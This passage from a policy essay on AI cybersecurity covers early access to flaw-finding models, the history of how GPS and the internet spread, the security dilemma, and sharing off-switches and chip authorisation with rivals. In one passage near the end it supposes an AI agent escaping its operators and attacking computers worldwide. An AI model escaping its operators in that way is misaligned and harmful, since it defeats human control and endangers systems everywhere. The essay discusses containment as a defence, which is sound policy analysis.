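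The public would allow the Pentagon less freedom than the directive does, though answers depend on how pollsters ask. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in late 2020, about three in five people opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But in survey experiments on Americans that Horowitz published in 2016, support rose considerably when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. His results suggest that opposition could weaken just when a government most wants to use the weapons. Both studies predate the Anthropic dispute and the drone war in Ukraine, so opinion may have changed.

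### Who gets protected first

Even a government that never misused its AI might protect some people much sooner than others. Under the June order, the agencies can see a powerful hacking model before the trusted partners do. A rural hospital or a small manufacturer usually waits for the public release, and that version may refuse much of the work a defender needs.

There is a good argument for giving AI models first to the companies that maintain widely used software. If Microsoft gets a model early and repairs Windows, every hospital that runs Windows benefits without using the model itself. If a thousand hospitals searched Windows separately, they would find many of the same flaws but couldn't repair any of them, because only Microsoft can change the code. Giving everyone the model at once would also give it to attackers.

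Systems that large companies' repairs don't reach remain vulnerable. Hospitals have old scanners that their makers no longer support, small firms have software that a contractor wrote ten years ago, and other organisations have weak security settings. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, through a remote-access service that didn't require a second form of identification. The attack, which could have been prevented without a frontier model, exposed data on about 190 million people and left many clinics unable to collect payment.

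Suppose, for illustration, that partners get a model 30 days after the agencies and need 60 days to write patches for the flaws they find with it, and that a hospital then takes 90 days to install the patches. The hospital is protected from those flaws after 180 days, which is just in time if attackers get a comparable model then. A hospital that takes a year to install the patches is exposed for about nine months. Giving partners the model on the first day would cut only one month from that, while paying someone to install the patches within 90 days would remove all of it.

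Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage. A large security company that has seen a model's findings can sell protection that a smaller rival can't yet offer. Customers may then move to the large company even if its engineers are no better. The government could reduce this advantage by rotating places among smaller firms, or by requiring partners to publish what they learn once patches are released.

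People in other countries depend on American decisions they have no vote on. A foreign hospital that relied on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 would have lost access to it under June's export controls. Britain is better placed than most countries because it has the AI Security Institute. A country with neither a testing institute nor a large software industry benefits mainly from the patches. Patches for shared software such as Linux or Windows can be very valuable, because a repair made for a bank in New York works equally well in Nairobi.

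Protection seems to spread most easily when it comes built into a product everyone already uses, and poorly when it requires access to a restricted model or a skilled person on site.

### How GPS and the internet spread

The American military has produced technology that people around the world use, and supporters of Aguirre's proposal might reasonably hope that it will do so again. The Pentagon began developing the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in September 1983, killing 269 people, the Reagan administration promised that civilians would be able to use GPS for free.

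The armed forces kept the most accurate GPS signal for themselves and deliberately added errors to the civilian one, which left users uncertain of their position by as much as 100 metres. Civilian engineers got round this by putting a receiver at a known position, measuring the error there and broadcasting a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had added. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in May 2000. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in a particular region, and it no longer needed to degrade it for everyone.

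GPS spread partly because an extra user costs nothing, since the satellites broadcast the same signal however many people use it. The military was paying for the satellites anyway and lost little by sharing the signal. The government also published the civilian signal's specifications, so any company could make a receiver without asking permission. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI estimated that GPS had brought the American economy about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s.

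The internet began with ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency started in 1969 to connect computers at universities and laboratories. The researchers published the network's technical rules for anyone to use. The agency also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build those rules into its version of the Unix operating system, which many universities adopted. In 1983 the military moved its operational traffic to a separate network, which made it easier to leave the rest open. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, then built a larger network for researchers. By 1995 commercial companies had taken over that network's role.

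The internet reached the public much more successfully than the technology to secure it did. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic rules, has said that he worked with the NSA on a secure version in the 1970s but could not share it with other researchers because the details were secret. Internet users got only the open part of the technology and spent decades adding encryption. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a proposal to let security agencies defend society, because the agency withheld the technology meant to protect users.

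Some AI defences, such as patches and methods for detecting backdoors, resemble GPS because they cost almost nothing to share. Access to a frontier model is different because every request uses expensive computing power and the user may be an attacker. Civilians got accurate GPS 17 years after Reagan's promise, but a defender with a lead of a few months over attackers can't wait that long for a military technology to reach the public. Its release therefore has to be planned and funded from the start, with a civilian body responsible for it.

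### When defence looks like a threat

A country that strengthens its defences can make its neighbours feel less safe, and they may arm themselves in response. The political scientist John Herz named this the "security dilemma" in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis explained that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, because waiting is then dangerous. It is also worse when the means of attack and defence look the same, because a state then can't show its peaceful intentions by what it builds. A fortress, for example, can't move, so it frightens the neighbours less than a tank does.

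Like a tank, AI that finds software flaws can be used for both attack and defence. When the NSA tests Mythos on American military networks, a Chinese official could see preparations to break into Chinese ones, and would be partly right, since the agency was reportedly evaluating it for that purpose too. Guarding a model's weights is less obviously threatening, but it could still alarm a rival that suspects the model is a weapon. A rival might suspect this if the agencies also refuse to say what their models can do.

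A simple game shows how much trust the two sides need. Suppose each can either report the flaws it finds or stockpile them. A state scores 4 if both report, 3 if it stockpiles while the other reports, 2 if both stockpile, and 1 if it reports while the other stockpiles. If *q* is the chance that the other side will report, reporting scores an average of 4*q* + (1 − *q*), and stockpiling scores 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Reporting is better only if *q* is above 50 per cent. Now suppose that repairs go out faster, so that a state which reports alone scores 1.5. The threshold falls to about 33 per cent. Faster patching at home can therefore make reporting the better choice, even if the rival is no more likely to report.

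Aguirre's programme has some parts that a rival could welcome and others that it would fear.

| Part of the programme | What a rival might think | Could the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to widely used software | Useful at home too | Yes, by releasing the patch |
| Proven off-switches and permission layers | Mostly harmless | Yes, by publishing the design and the proof |
| Vaults for model weights | American models become harder to steal | Perhaps, but the rival's models would become harder to steal as well |
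| Chips that need authorisation | A threat if Americans hold the codes | Only if the rival controls its own codes |
| Models that find flaws | A weapon | Probably not |

American officials in the 1960s spoke publicly about the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so better Soviet locks were in America's interest. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. An agent that escapes its operators could attack computers in any country, so American hospitals are safer if Chinese laboratories also know how to contain their agents.

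Sharing the locks proved harder in practice. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving Pakistan the technology after the attacks of September 2001. It decided against this, partly because of legal limits on helping other countries with nuclear weapons, and instead spent almost $100 million on other help, such as equipment and training. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

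China has had a similar worry about AI chips. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress proposed location checks for exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip it sold in China had a backdoor. Nvidia denied it. American officials should be able to understand this worry, because the Pentagon's rule against vendors disabling its systems comes from the same fear.

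A rival is more likely to accept a published design than a finished product. Chinese engineers could check an American proof about an off-switch, build the device themselves and keep the only codes, so they would not have to trust the NSA. A government with better control over its AI might be more willing to put it in weapons, just as a nuclear state might be more willing to move its warheads around if they had more secure locks. That risk seems worth taking for an off-switch, which mainly prevents accidents. It is harder to justify for anything that also makes an autonomous weapon more accurate.
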